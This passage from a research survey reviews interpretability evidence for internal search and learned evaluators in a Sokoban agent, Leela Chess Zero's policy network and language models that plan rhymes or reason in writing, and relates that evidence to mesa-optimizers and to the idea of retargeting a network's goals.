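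They also examined four more networks trained from different random starting points. An automatic procedure found 21 to 28 box-movement channels and 6 to 8 agent channels in each. All four networks had both short-term and long-term channels and kernels that extend paths in both directions, and most showed the winner-takes-all pattern. The procedure's labels for the main network agreed only moderately with the manual ones, but this much agreement would be unlikely by chance. Training this architecture on this game seems to produce the mechanism reliably. Other architectures may learn something different, although Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in another type of network that plays Sokoban.

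### The case for a learned value function

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network the first known example of an agentic mesa-optimizer. The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer requires an internal search and an objective that the network explicitly represents. The claim that the network searches is well supported. For the objective, they argue that a path's activation serves as a value function, the evaluator in a classical search.

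Path activations in the Sokoban network resemble a chess engine's values in two ways. A wall at the end of a path lowers the activation of the squares that lead there, just as a bad result at the end of a line lowers the value of the moves that lead to it. The network also keeps the path with the strongest activation, as an engine plays the move with the best value. Path activations therefore qualify as values if a value only has to collect information about how an option turns out and then determine which option is chosen.

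Taufeeque and colleagues put this more strongly in an earlier version of the paper. They presented path activations as an analogue of a value function in a section called "The Valuation Mechanism", and they claimed to have located the network's "learned value function". In the later version, they describe the same mechanisms under the heading of pruning paths, and the abstract refers to a "planning-like algorithm" without mentioning value. They changed the emphasis but did not retract the claim, since in an appendix to the later version they still list a value function among the four components of a search and match parts of the network to all four.

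In their earlier discussion, they also note that the network's criterion differs from the training reward. Training penalized every step, but path activations do not record path length. They call this difference benign because the network usually finds the shortest path anyway.

### Taking 13 steps instead of 7

The network usually finds short paths because they are complete sooner. If each end of a path grows by one square per round, the ends of a 7-square path meet after four rounds and those of a 13-square path after seven. By then the short path has gained strength and suppressed the long one, so no part of the network needs to compare their lengths.

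If this account is right, the network should take the longer path when that path has a head start. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two routes from a box to a target, 13 steps long on the left and 7 on the right. They wrote both routes into the network's starting activations, except for the last two squares of each. The network extended both to the target, but the left route arrived with higher activation because the kernels for straight extension, which are stronger, had filled in its last squares. The competition then removed the shorter route, and the network took the 13-step one.

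Next they left three squares missing on the left-hand route and two on the right. This time the network kept the right-hand route and dropped the long left-hand one. They conclude that the network prioritizes connecting a valid path quickly over choosing a short one.

With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the six additional steps reduce the total reward by 0.6 points. An evaluator that estimated the training reward would have picked the shorter route in both versions of the test, because the routes were the same in both. The outcome changed with how much of each route was still missing, which has nothing to do with how good the route is.

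The experiment used a single hand-built level and a state that the network would hardly ever reach by itself. It shows what the competition responds to but doesn't suggest that the network often takes detours. The account also can't explain some of the agent's behaviour. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues don't know how the network decides when to switch, so some part of it may be sensitive to distance in a way that nobody has found. At other times, moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle changes which plan wins, even though neither change makes the new winner a better plan.

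### The plan and its score are the same numbers

Unlike a chess engine, which stores a position separately from its value, the Sokoban network uses the same activation to represent part of a plan and its score. Activation of a box-right channel on a square represents a planned push to the right from that square, and the strength of the activation is the score used to compare that plan with alternatives. An experimenter who raises a path's score therefore also adds the path to the plan.

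This may explain why the value probe failed in 2024. The probe was meant to detect a plan's value separately from the plan itself, and the network may have no such separate representation. A failed probe can't prove this, but the mechanism discovered later gives a good reason to expect the failure.

The network's value head predicts future reward, so it may look more like an evaluator, but the policy head chooses the agent's moves during play. The training algorithm uses the value head's predictions to adjust the weights. Taufeeque and colleagues think the value head probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, it gets the plan's length only from a plan that other parts of the network have already built.

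The entity channels don't qualify either. They mark the target squares, and so represent where the boxes should go, but they don't rate one way of getting a box there above another. The network's objective is spread over several places. The marks supply the destinations, the negative values at obstacles exclude impossible paths, and the speed at which paths grow favours short ones.

The last of these matters most for retargeting, because it means the generator contains part of the criterion. Suppose an engineer wanted the agent to take the longest safe route to each target. The network stores no penalty of 0.1 whose sign the engineer could change. Reversing the competition so that the weaker path wins would not help either. A path may be weak because it is long and still incomplete or because it has run into a wall, so the reversed network would probably choose blocked paths as readily as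 long ones.

### Judging the four criteria

The network's channels represent candidate paths before the agent commits to one. Each path specifies the squares that a box would pass through, and another path can still replace it. These candidates are mostly parts of a solution, such as a route for one box. None of the studies shows the network holding two complete solutions to a level and comparing them.

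The network also scores candidate paths by their strength, which reflects only whether a path is open, how soon it connects and how straight it runs. Checking whether a path is open is a real assessment of consequences, because the negative signal comes from what would happen if the agent followed the path. The other two properties affect strength as by-products of how paths grow. Evaluation in this network is therefore closer to checking that a plan works than to estimating its reward.

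There is very good evidence that selection depends on the scores. In experiments, changing the activations changed the choice, removing the competition let both paths survive, and removing one square from a path reversed a choice. By the first three criteria, the network therefore searches in the strict sense that excludes an ordinary classifier. This matters for the wider debate because it shows that model-free training can produce an internal search without anyone building one in. Beren Millidge doubted that this could happen for powerful searches in networks without loops. The DRC has loops, so finding a search there is less surprising.

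On the fourth criterion, the studies give no evidence of a separable evaluator and some evidence against one. Nobody has replaced the network's criterion for judging plans and seen it plan well for a new one. The edits that worked changed the plan, and they don't seem to last. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing an inferior plan on the network in 2024, it usually formed a better one and followed it. The network still had its old criterion and went back to it, much as a system would if someone had edited a subgoal and left the main goal alone.

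Whether to call such a network a mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represents". The label is fair if an objective counts as explicit whenever researchers can work out from the weights what a search selects for, but it seems too strong if the objective must be a part of the network that assesses plans and is separate from them. The stricter reading is the relevant one for the retargeting proposal, because an engineer needs a component to overwrite.

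Taufeeque and colleagues hope that, if language model agents also search internally, researchers will be able to find, audit and correct the agents' goals. Their own work supports part of this hope. They found that the network's criterion differs from its training reward, and confirmed this with an experiment designed to test it. This was a small audit of a learned objective, and it did not require a separable evaluator. They have not yet shown how to correct such an objective.

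### Why retargeting is hard in Sokoban

Bush considers retargeting infeasible in Sokoban, but *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* doesn't explain why. The likely reason is that the game has only one goal. Every level ends when all the boxes are on targets, and any box may go on any target. An experimenter can change the route or the pairing of boxes with targets, as Bush and colleagues did, but the final state is the same. Like the maze network, this one was never trained on any other goal.

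Sokoban's rules allow other goals, such as lining the boxes up along a wall or finishing with exactly one target empty. So the difficulty probably lies less in the game than in what a network learns when its goal never changes.

An experimenter might still be able to retarget the agent in a limited way by erasing a target from the entity channels and marking another square. The backward paths might then start from that square, and the agent might push a box to it. The kernels that start paths directly from the picture would need the same change. None of these studies reports trying this. As with the edited cheese location in the maze, success would show that the planner accepts new destinations, but the agent would still be following the rule that boxes belong on marked squares.

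## Leela's chess network playing without its search

Leela Chess Zero normally compares moves using a hand-written tree search. With the search switched off, it runs the network once and plays the move the policy head rates most probable. It still plays well, and a program that used only the policy head of a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2,600 on Lichess. The policy head was trained to imitate the results of search, so the network may have stored those results as heuristics or learned to do some searching within a single pass. Unlike the Sokoban network, the Leela network has no loops, so any search has to fit into its 15 layers.

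Three studies have examined the same Leela network, a transformer. It keeps a list of 768 numbers, called a state, for each of the 64 squares. Every layer updates all 64 states and has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. The policy head scores each move using only the final states of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands (the target square), and the network converts these scores into probabilities. Information about a move is mostly stored in the states of the squares involved in it, so researchers have a good idea of where to look.

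### Evidence of look-ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that Leela's network uses information about future moves. Many positions don't require this, so they selected difficult ones. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of play. They discarded a puzzle if a much weaker network gave more than 10% probability to any move the player had to find. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, because a network that misses a line probably doesn't represent it. To keep the opponent's reply fairly obvious, they required the weak network to give it at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

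In one position, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, the state of h4 should affect whether it moves the knight to g6.

They tested this by activation patching. For each puzzle, they slightly altered the position, for example by adding or removing a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They chose alterations that the weak network hardly reacted to, so that the difference would matter mainly to a more sophisticated method. They then copied the activations for one square, at one layer, from the altered position's run into the original run. They measured the effect as the drop in the log odds of the winning move, where the log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)).

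Copying the third move's target square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than this one, the first move's target and the altered square, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to 37%. In early layers the altered square mattered most, since nothing else in the input differed. The third move's target became important in the middle layers, and the first move's target dominated in the last ones.

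One attention head, L12H12, seems to carry much of the information from the third move's square to the first move's. It has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. When Jenner and colleagues set only the weight connecting these two squares to zero, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together generally had a much smaller effect.

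Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the network's 360. If the third move puts a rook on h4, rook heads could carry information about what a rook there would attack. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, they blocked the information that heads matching the third move's piece carried away from its target square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of those puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is good evidence that the network works out some consequences of a move it has not yet reached.

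A probe predicted the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The patching and ablation results show that the network also uses information stored on that square. Jenner and colleagues did not train these interventions to have a large effect, so the inflation that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured doesn't arise.

The results apply most clearly to sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the first move's target square, usually to capture the piece that just moved there. When the reply lands elsewhere, the effects are generally weaker, and L12H12's connection from the third move to the first matters less than its other connections combined.

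Jenner and colleagues also say that they studied only a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several, a process they say one might call search. Their findings therefore support only part of the 2019 conjecture that a strong chess network would learn something like a tree search. A network could use the rook's future move to strengthen its preference for the knight sacrifice without representing a rejected alternative.

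### Longer lines and a second candidate

Cruz (2025) extended the analysis to longer lines in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Patching showed effects from the squares of the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. The seventh move's effect was small, and probes found its square only slightly more accurately than in a random network, so the seventh move is probably near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

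The strength of the effects depended on the pattern of squares in the line. L12H12 responded most to a pattern in which the player moves to a square, the opponent replies on the same square and the player then moves somewhere else. It could respond to this pattern at moves one to three, three to five or five to seven, so the network seems to use some of the same components at different distances into the future. L12H12 was also more important in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more important in lines that did not.

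In one group of five-move puzzles, Cruz found the fourth move, which is the opponent's, harder to decode from the network than the fifth, which is the player's. This is slight evidence that the network doesn't step through a line in order, because a tree search works out the opponent's reply before it considers the next move. The result could also arise because the network stores the opponent's moves in a form that the probes decode less well.

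To look for alternatives, Cruz searched more than four million Lichess puzzles for positions where Leela gave each of two first moves at least 30% probability. Leela also had to give at least 70% probability to the continuation of each line over the next two moves. Cruz excluded checkmates and required the first and third moves of the two lines to land on four different squares, which left only 609 puzzles.

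With the two lines labeled A and B, patching the target square of B's first move consistently made the network more likely to play A, and vice versa. Patching the target square of B's third move often had the same effect. The network therefore represents a continuation of B that affects its choice, even though it may choose A. This goes beyond what Jenner and colleagues showed, and it meets the first criterion for search, that options exist before the choice and can still be rejected.

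An increase in move A's log odds when patching lowers move B's score is weaker evidence that the network compares the lines. Move probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering B's score alone raises A's probability. Suppose A and B each have 45%, and all other moves share the remaining 10%. If patching lowers only B's score, by 1, B falls to 23% and A rises to 63%, which increases A's log odds by 0.73. Separate rules that scored each move without regard to the others would produce the same pattern.

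Comparing A with a third move, C, could help separate the two explanations. If the network scores A independently of B, damaging B should not change the ratio of A's probability to C's. If the two lines compete inside the network, as paths do in the Sokoban network, that ratio should rise. Cruz reports changes in log odds, which combine the two effects.

The behaviour of L12H12 suggests that the network scores lines independently. In the two-line puzzles, it mostly moved information from each line's third move to the same line's first move, and little between lines. Cruz found some exchange between lines in handmade positions with two different checkmates, but such positions may never have appeared in the network's training data.

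These results satisfy the first three criteria for search only on a generous reading. The lines exist, the program plays the move with the highest score, and each move's score depends on its continuation, which is more than an ordinary classifier does. But nobody has shown that the network evaluates the positions at the ends of the lines by a common standard. Cruz also says that the study can't settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

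### Puzzles solved in the middle and lost at the end

Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles it gets wrong and found that an earlier layer had often favoured the right move.

Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if its later layers contributed nothing. It feeds the activations after one layer to the ordinary output head. Leela rescales its activations in every layer, so they kept the rescaling and set everything else that the later layers add to zero. They then applied the policy head to all 64 squares. They were looking for disagreements with the final output, so it matters that no part of the lens is trained to match it.

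Later layers produce stronger moves, but the improvement is uneven. In a tournament between policies read from different layers, the policy after layer 5 was rated 993 and the policy after layer 10 only 1,082. Ratings then rose to 1,670 after layer 13, the second to last, and 2,268 for the full network. The final head was trained to read the last layer, so its readings may understate what the middle layers contain.

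A forgotten puzzle is one whose solution ranks first at an earlier layer but not in the final output. Using essentially the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 such puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They also required the network to find the rest of the line once given the first move, so it was able to follow these lines. About 46% ended in checkmate, and in roughly half of those the player could mate on the second move.

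The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles. Most of the correct moves were checks or captures, but in 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these positions and found look-ahead largely intact, which counts against the obvious explanation that it fails there. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect, and zeroing the same connection in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

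A more difficult objection is that the middle layers may have found the solutions with a crude rule. Most solutions are checks or captures, so a rule that favours forcing moves would get many right without looking ahead. Sandmann and colleagues tested this on 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the correct move was still ranked first after layer 13. When they deleted the one connection in L12H12, the correct move lost first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they deleted all the head's other connections. Deleting the corresponding connection in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%.

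Look-ahead therefore produces a good share of the middle-layer solutions. The rest may depend on look-ahead through other connections, as Sandmann and colleagues suggest, or on simple rules. The claim that the network computes solutions by look-ahead and then loses them is better supported for many of the 8,648 solutions than for all of them.

### A late shift to safe play

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the solution survives until the very last processing step, the final layer's feed-forward part, which works on each square separately. To find out what the late layers favour, Sandmann and colleagues used the handcrafted evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, such as king safety and threats. For a concept c and layer ℓ, they calculated

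Σ p_ℓ(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)], summed over the legal moves m

where p_ℓ(m) is the probability that the lens gives to move m at that layer. The result is the average change in the concept if someone picked moves according to that layer. Over 10,000 positions from games between engines, the early and middle layers favoured threatening the opponent and exposing the opponent's king. The late layers gave more weight to protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

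Sandmann and colleagues then steered the network away from caution. They calculated which change to the activations would make the full network favour reducing the opponent's threats, and added the opposite change at every square. They derived the direction from ordinary games, not puzzles. At layer 13, this raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%. With one fixed strength, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that weren't used to choose it. Random directions helped much less.

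They conclude that learned preferences for safe play override solutions found by look-ahead. The steering result supports this but doesn't rule out other explanations, because steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier solution to restore. Sacrifices work in puzzles far more often than in ordinary positions, so a general push towards aggression should solve some of them anyway. Steering recovered forgotten puzzles in the same set at a much higher rate, 62.4%, as one would expect if caution had suppressed many of their solutions.

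Steering at layer 2 further supports this. The network solved nearly as many puzzles, and in the forgotten puzzles it recovered, about three quarters of the correct move's gain in log odds appeared only in the final layer. Steering towards aggression at an early layer therefore works mainly by weakening what the last layer does. Sandmann and colleagues don't yet know exactly how the network implements these preferences.

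A single steering vector changes how much weight the network gives to threats across thousands of positions, but this doesn't show that steering edits an evaluator. The vector comes from the moves' effects on threats, and a network with separate rules for quiet and forcing moves would respond in much the same way. The steered network also still played to win at chess, so the experiment adjusts how cautiously it plays without giving it a new criterion.

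### What training would have asked for

The late layers might be doing what training rewarded. If the search used to train the policy head undervalued sacrifices, the network would have learned to avoid them. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running that search, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network to play the solution.

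The mistake therefore comes from the network and not from its training objective. A preference for safe moves probably helps the network in most games, and training gave little incentive to correct it in the rare positions where a sacrifice wins. The last layer is useful overall. On puzzles that the full network solves, the policy read after layer 13 would get the first move right only 76.7% of the time.

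Leela finds most of the forgotten solutions when its ordinary search is switched back on. The table gives the percentage of forgotten puzzles in which the engine plays the correct first move, both with the network's normal policy and with the policy read after layer 13.

| Search budget, in positions | Normal policy | Policy after layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
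| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The zero in the first row is true by definition, because the normal policy gets these puzzles wrong. The other rows resemble a mild form of the pruned searcher's problem. The policy proposes the winning move too rarely, and the search needs extra visits before its evaluator can correct this.

### An evaluator that doesn't choose the move

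Sandmann and colleagues played the correct move and the network's chosen move in each forgotten puzzle, then ran the network on the resulting positions. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the value head gave the player a higher chance of winning after the correct move. The average chance after that move was 75.6%.

The network therefore contains a good evaluator that does not affect the choice of move when the search is off. The policy and value heads take the same final activations as input, but neither receives the other's output. If an engineer replaced the value head with one that counts pawns, the network would still play the same moves in a single pass. The replacement could change the moves only if a program used the scores to compare them. Under the definition of search used here, the value head is the evaluator of the whole engine but not of the policy.

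The 97.0% comes from separate passes on positions one move later. Those passes hadn't taken place when the policy head chose its move, so it couldn't use their scores. The figure therefore doesn't show that the network had identified the better move as winning and played another.

On the puzzle position itself, the value head is as wrong as the policy head. In forgotten puzzles it gives the player, on average, a 21.6% chance of winning, 42.1% of drawing and 36.3% of losing. In solved puzzles the chance of winning is 63.0%. The two heads agree on the same input, and the conflict appears only after the move has been played.

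Sandmann and colleagues explain the low figure with a standard equation for values. If s is the current position and p(m) is the policy's probability for move m, then

V(s) = Σ p(m) · V(position after m), summed over the legal moves

The value of a position is thus an average of the values that follow, weighted by how likely the policy is to play each move. Averaging the value head's predictions this way gave a 23.0% chance of winning, close to its direct estimate of 21.6%. The correct move contributed about 12.8 percentage points, more than half of the total, because the policy gave it an average probability of 16.9% and the value head gave it a 75.7% chance of winning.

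The value head's low prediction weighs against one kind of internal search, in which the middle layers score the solution's line by its result, keep the best score and make it available to both heads. If the network searched this way, the value head should give a winning chance near 76% before the move is played. A high prediction would also have suited the value head's training, because search chose the moves in the training games and nearly always finds these solutions. Yet the prediction is 21.6%, even though the network represents moves from the winning line.

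The argument covers only positions where the network fails, and it doesn't rule out a score that appears in the middle layers and disappears before the end. Applying the logit lens to the value head would be a simple way to check. If the predicted chance of winning was high after layer 13 and fell in the last layer, the late layers would be discarding an assessment as well as a move.

### Looking for an internal evaluator

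An evaluator inside the policy's computation would have to produce a score for each candidate move before the policy head computes its output. The score would most likely appear on the target square of the candidate's first move, around layers 12 and 13, since information about the third move arrives there. It would reflect how well the line ends. A quiet move and a queen sacrifice that both win should get similar scores, and a tempting sacrifice that fails should get a low one.

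To look for internal evaluations of candidate moves, researchers could take many ordinary positions, play every legal move in each, and record the value head's prediction for each resulting position. They would then train a probe to predict this number from the network's activations on the original position, at the squares involved in the move. The probe would have to work even for moves the network rejects, and do much better than one trained on a network with random weights.

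The main difficulty is that good moves usually have both high values and high policy scores, so the probe might only measure how much the network favours a move. Forgotten puzzles help separate the two, because the correct move has an average winning chance of 75.6% once it is on the board, but the final policy's median probability for it is only 15.9%. However, a middle layer may still favour the move, and the probe could be picking up that preference. The fairest comparison would be between moves that the logit lens scores equally at the same layer but that lead to different results. If the probe still ranked them correctly, the network would contain an assessment of the outcome that is separate from its preference at that layer.

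The next step would be to edit the network's score for its second-choice move so that it picks that move, and to compare the result with copying in the whole internal state from a similar position where that move really is best. To test whether the evaluator is separable, researchers would then have to change the value of an outcome, for instance by making checkmate undesirable. If the network stores the value of checkmate in one place, one edit should make it avoid mates by rooks, queens and knights alike, including patterns the researchers never used to find the edit, without changing how it handles lines that only win material. If each mating pattern has its own rule, an edit found on rook mates would not change how the network handles other mates.

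Cruz's results suggest that this could be difficult. The network seems to use partly different heads for lines that end in mate than for other lines, so it may have no common scale for comparing them. An edit at layer 12 might also leave a second copy of the scoring routine at layer 13 unchanged.

For a full swap test, the new goal could be to force the opponent to capture the network's queen within three moves. Chess suits this test better than the maze or Craftax because an ordinary program can search every line of that length and list all the moves that achieve the goal. Researchers could then measure how often the edited network picks one of those moves, and whether it still does when the right first move looks pointless until the third move.

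## Language models that plan rhymes and reason in writing

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one pass through the network. It could search at two levels. Within a pass, it might compare possible continuations before it writes the next token. Over many passes, it can write down a possible answer, read it back, check it and try another. The two levels need separate evidence, because a model could reason carefully in writing even if each pass used only heuristics.

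### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of planning within a forward pass comes from rhyming couplets. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before choosing a rhyme at the end.

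To trace what happened, the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network. It consists of 30 million features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable concept. The researchers used the substitute to work out which features raised or lowered the activity of others, then tested the resulting explanation by changing activations in Claude itself.

At the line break before the second line, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later helped produce the word "like" by activating features that respond to comparisons, so Claude was writing towards "rabbit" before reaching it.

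When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. They then injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the "green" injection produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at each token in turn, which had an effect only at the line break.

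Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan, or the substitute network may lack some of the features. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they published are successes.

### What selects "rabbit"

The model's planning of the couplet meets two of the four criteria for search fairly well. The model represents two candidates before it chooses one and rejects the other. Suppressing the chosen candidate makes the model choose the other, as lowering a candidate's score should in a search, so the choice depends on how active the candidates are.

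It is less clear that anything evaluates the candidate words. The sound features activate every candidate that fits the rhyme, and the carrot in the first line presumably favours "rabbit" over "habit". If so, each word's activation is a sum of associations, much like the votes for an answer in the arithmetic models. An evaluator would assess where each word leads, such as how good a line ending in it could be. Lindsey and colleagues do not report any such assessment.

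The "green" injection is some evidence against a separate check for rhyme, because "green" doesn't rhyme with "light". If an evaluator rated candidates for rhyme after they appeared, it should have given "green" a low score, and Claude should have gone back to a word like "night". Instead, Claude composed a line leading up to "green". The activation seems to be both the candidate and its score, as it was in the Sokoban network.

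This isn't conclusive, because a strong enough injection could overwhelm a check that works at normal strengths. Jacopin (2026) notes in *Planning or Improvisation?* that Lindsey and colleagues did not document how strong their injections were. Their tracing method also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it would miss any selection that works by changing where the model attends.

A better test would use two rhyme words that the first line suggests equally strongly, only one of which allows a sensible second line under a rule in the prompt, such as a fixed number of syllables. If that word is more active than the other at the line break, the model has probably assessed what second line each would allow.

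### Rhyme planning in other models

Later studies disagree about how common such planning is, partly because they test different things. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) distinguish forward planning, where an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word, from backward planning, where the same representation also shapes the words leading up to it. A model that only planned forward could choose "rabbit" early and still write a line that it ends awkwardly.

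One study tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on completing sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article depends on the word after it ("an accountant"). The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. Since "accountant" comes right after the article, this is backward planning over a very short distance.

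Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but little backward planning when models wrote couplets. They steered the models by suppressing the features for the first line's rhyme and strengthening those for another. The largest models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with their usual rhyming accuracy of about 60%. But the words they wrote leading up to the new rhyme didn't make it more likely, because with steering still on, the models were just as likely to reach it from the original words.

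Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over many first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at a single token. In all but the models that were worst at rhyming, this steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes. They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, and had the model fill in the missing word. The model completed steered lines with the new rhyme about as often as it completed ordinary lines with their original rhyme.

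The difference between the two tests may explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering, each of which strongly favors a rhyme by itself, and this could hide a modest contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed both, so even a weak hint in those words would affect the result. The words before a rhyme probably carry some information about it, but in the Qwen models there may be very little.

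The location of the edit also affects how strongly it suggests planning. In most of the models, Maar and colleagues' steering worked only when applied at the last word of the first line, the word to be rhymed. Changing the activations there is close to changing the prompt. A model that processes "pain" as though it were "sick" will rhyme with "sick" whether it plans or improvises. The effect of an edit at the line break is harder to explain this way.

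*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the two places directly using activation patching, which here meant copying in the state from a poem with a different rhyme. The models tested had up to 70 billion parameters. The table combines these results with those for two other models.

| Model | Edit at the line break | Edit at the word to be rhymed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | Line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases | No effect in the carrot poem |
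| Gemma-3-27B (Ma and Rui) | New rhyme in up to 63% of samples | Works in early layers, then drops sharply around layer 30 |
| Gemma2 9B (Maar and colleagues) | Works slightly less well than at the word | Works |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B (Ma and Rui) | Almost no effect | Works in every layer |

In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30, and Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, so it is uncertain (95% interval 48% to 78%). Probes could also read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, even though patching showed that these models hardly used it there.

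Small models seem to plan less. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before that word, so the model apparently improvised.

In four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, Jacopin replaced the entire state at the line break, in every layer, with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. When Jacopin injected a rhyme word at the line break, it usually became the first word of the new line and the rhyme stayed the same. Jacopin calls this a boundary condition on the Claude result, not a refutation of it, which seems right because these models are much smaller than Claude.

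Gemma-2-2B plans in some programming tasks. Nainani and colleagues describe a task in which the model had to write code that sorts pairs of items by their second element, which the code indexes as 1. When the model was about to write a comma, a feature for the later "1" was already active. When they suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote the sorting rule.

One definition of planning requires that suppressing the feature for a later token changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token. This test detects commitment to one future token, but does not require any alternative to be present. Most studies of other models share this limitation. They show look-ahead, in that information about a later word shapes earlier words, but not that the model compared several candidates for that later word.

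The evidence also gives little support to John Wentworth's expectation of a reusable search routine. Hanna and Ameisen think their models learned to plan piecemeal, with different mechanisms for articles and for couplets. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma2 9B uses different attention heads for rhyming and for answering questions. Both findings are consistent with a collection of task-specific planning mechanisms. But planning improved with model size in both studies, so larger models might have a more general mechanism.

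### Signals that an answer is right

If a reasoning model has an internal evaluator, some of its activations should distinguish good answers from bad ones while it is still working. Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning steps before their final answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split these chains at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", so that each piece ended with an intermediate answer. They then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each intermediate answer was correct.

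On maths and logic problems, the probes scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one more than 70% of the time, and more than 90% of the time for the best combination of model and test. A probe could also predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it. Its accuracy peaked at 79% near the end of a piece and was only 14% lower a tenth of the way through. There is little to check that early, so part of the signal may reflect how hard the problem is rather than an assessment of the answer.

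Zhang and colleagues used the probe to stop the model once an intermediate answer looked reliable, which reduced the amount of text by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. They conclude that the models encode correctness but fail to use it. The models clearly don't stop as soon as they could, but the signal might still influence something else, such as which intermediate answer becomes the final one. Only an intervention could show whether it does, and Zhang and colleagues did not edit the signal.

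*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) criticizes the study for this gap. It adds that the maths problems in one of the tests were public before the models were trained, so a probe might partly detect memorized answers. It instead steers models along directions associated with correctness, including directions optimized for that purpose, and measures changes in both accuracy and the reasoning text. Measuring both is useful because steering can raise accuracy just by changing a model's habits, for example by discouraging it from switching approaches too often.

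*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained probes on models that solved maths problems in numbered steps, and tried to steer the models by blending activations from correct solutions into wrong ones. It concludes that the error signal is "Diagnostic, Not Causal", as its full title puts it. If so, an observer could use the signal to catch mistakes, but it would not be an evaluator in the sense used here, because the model's choice of answer wouldn't depend on it.

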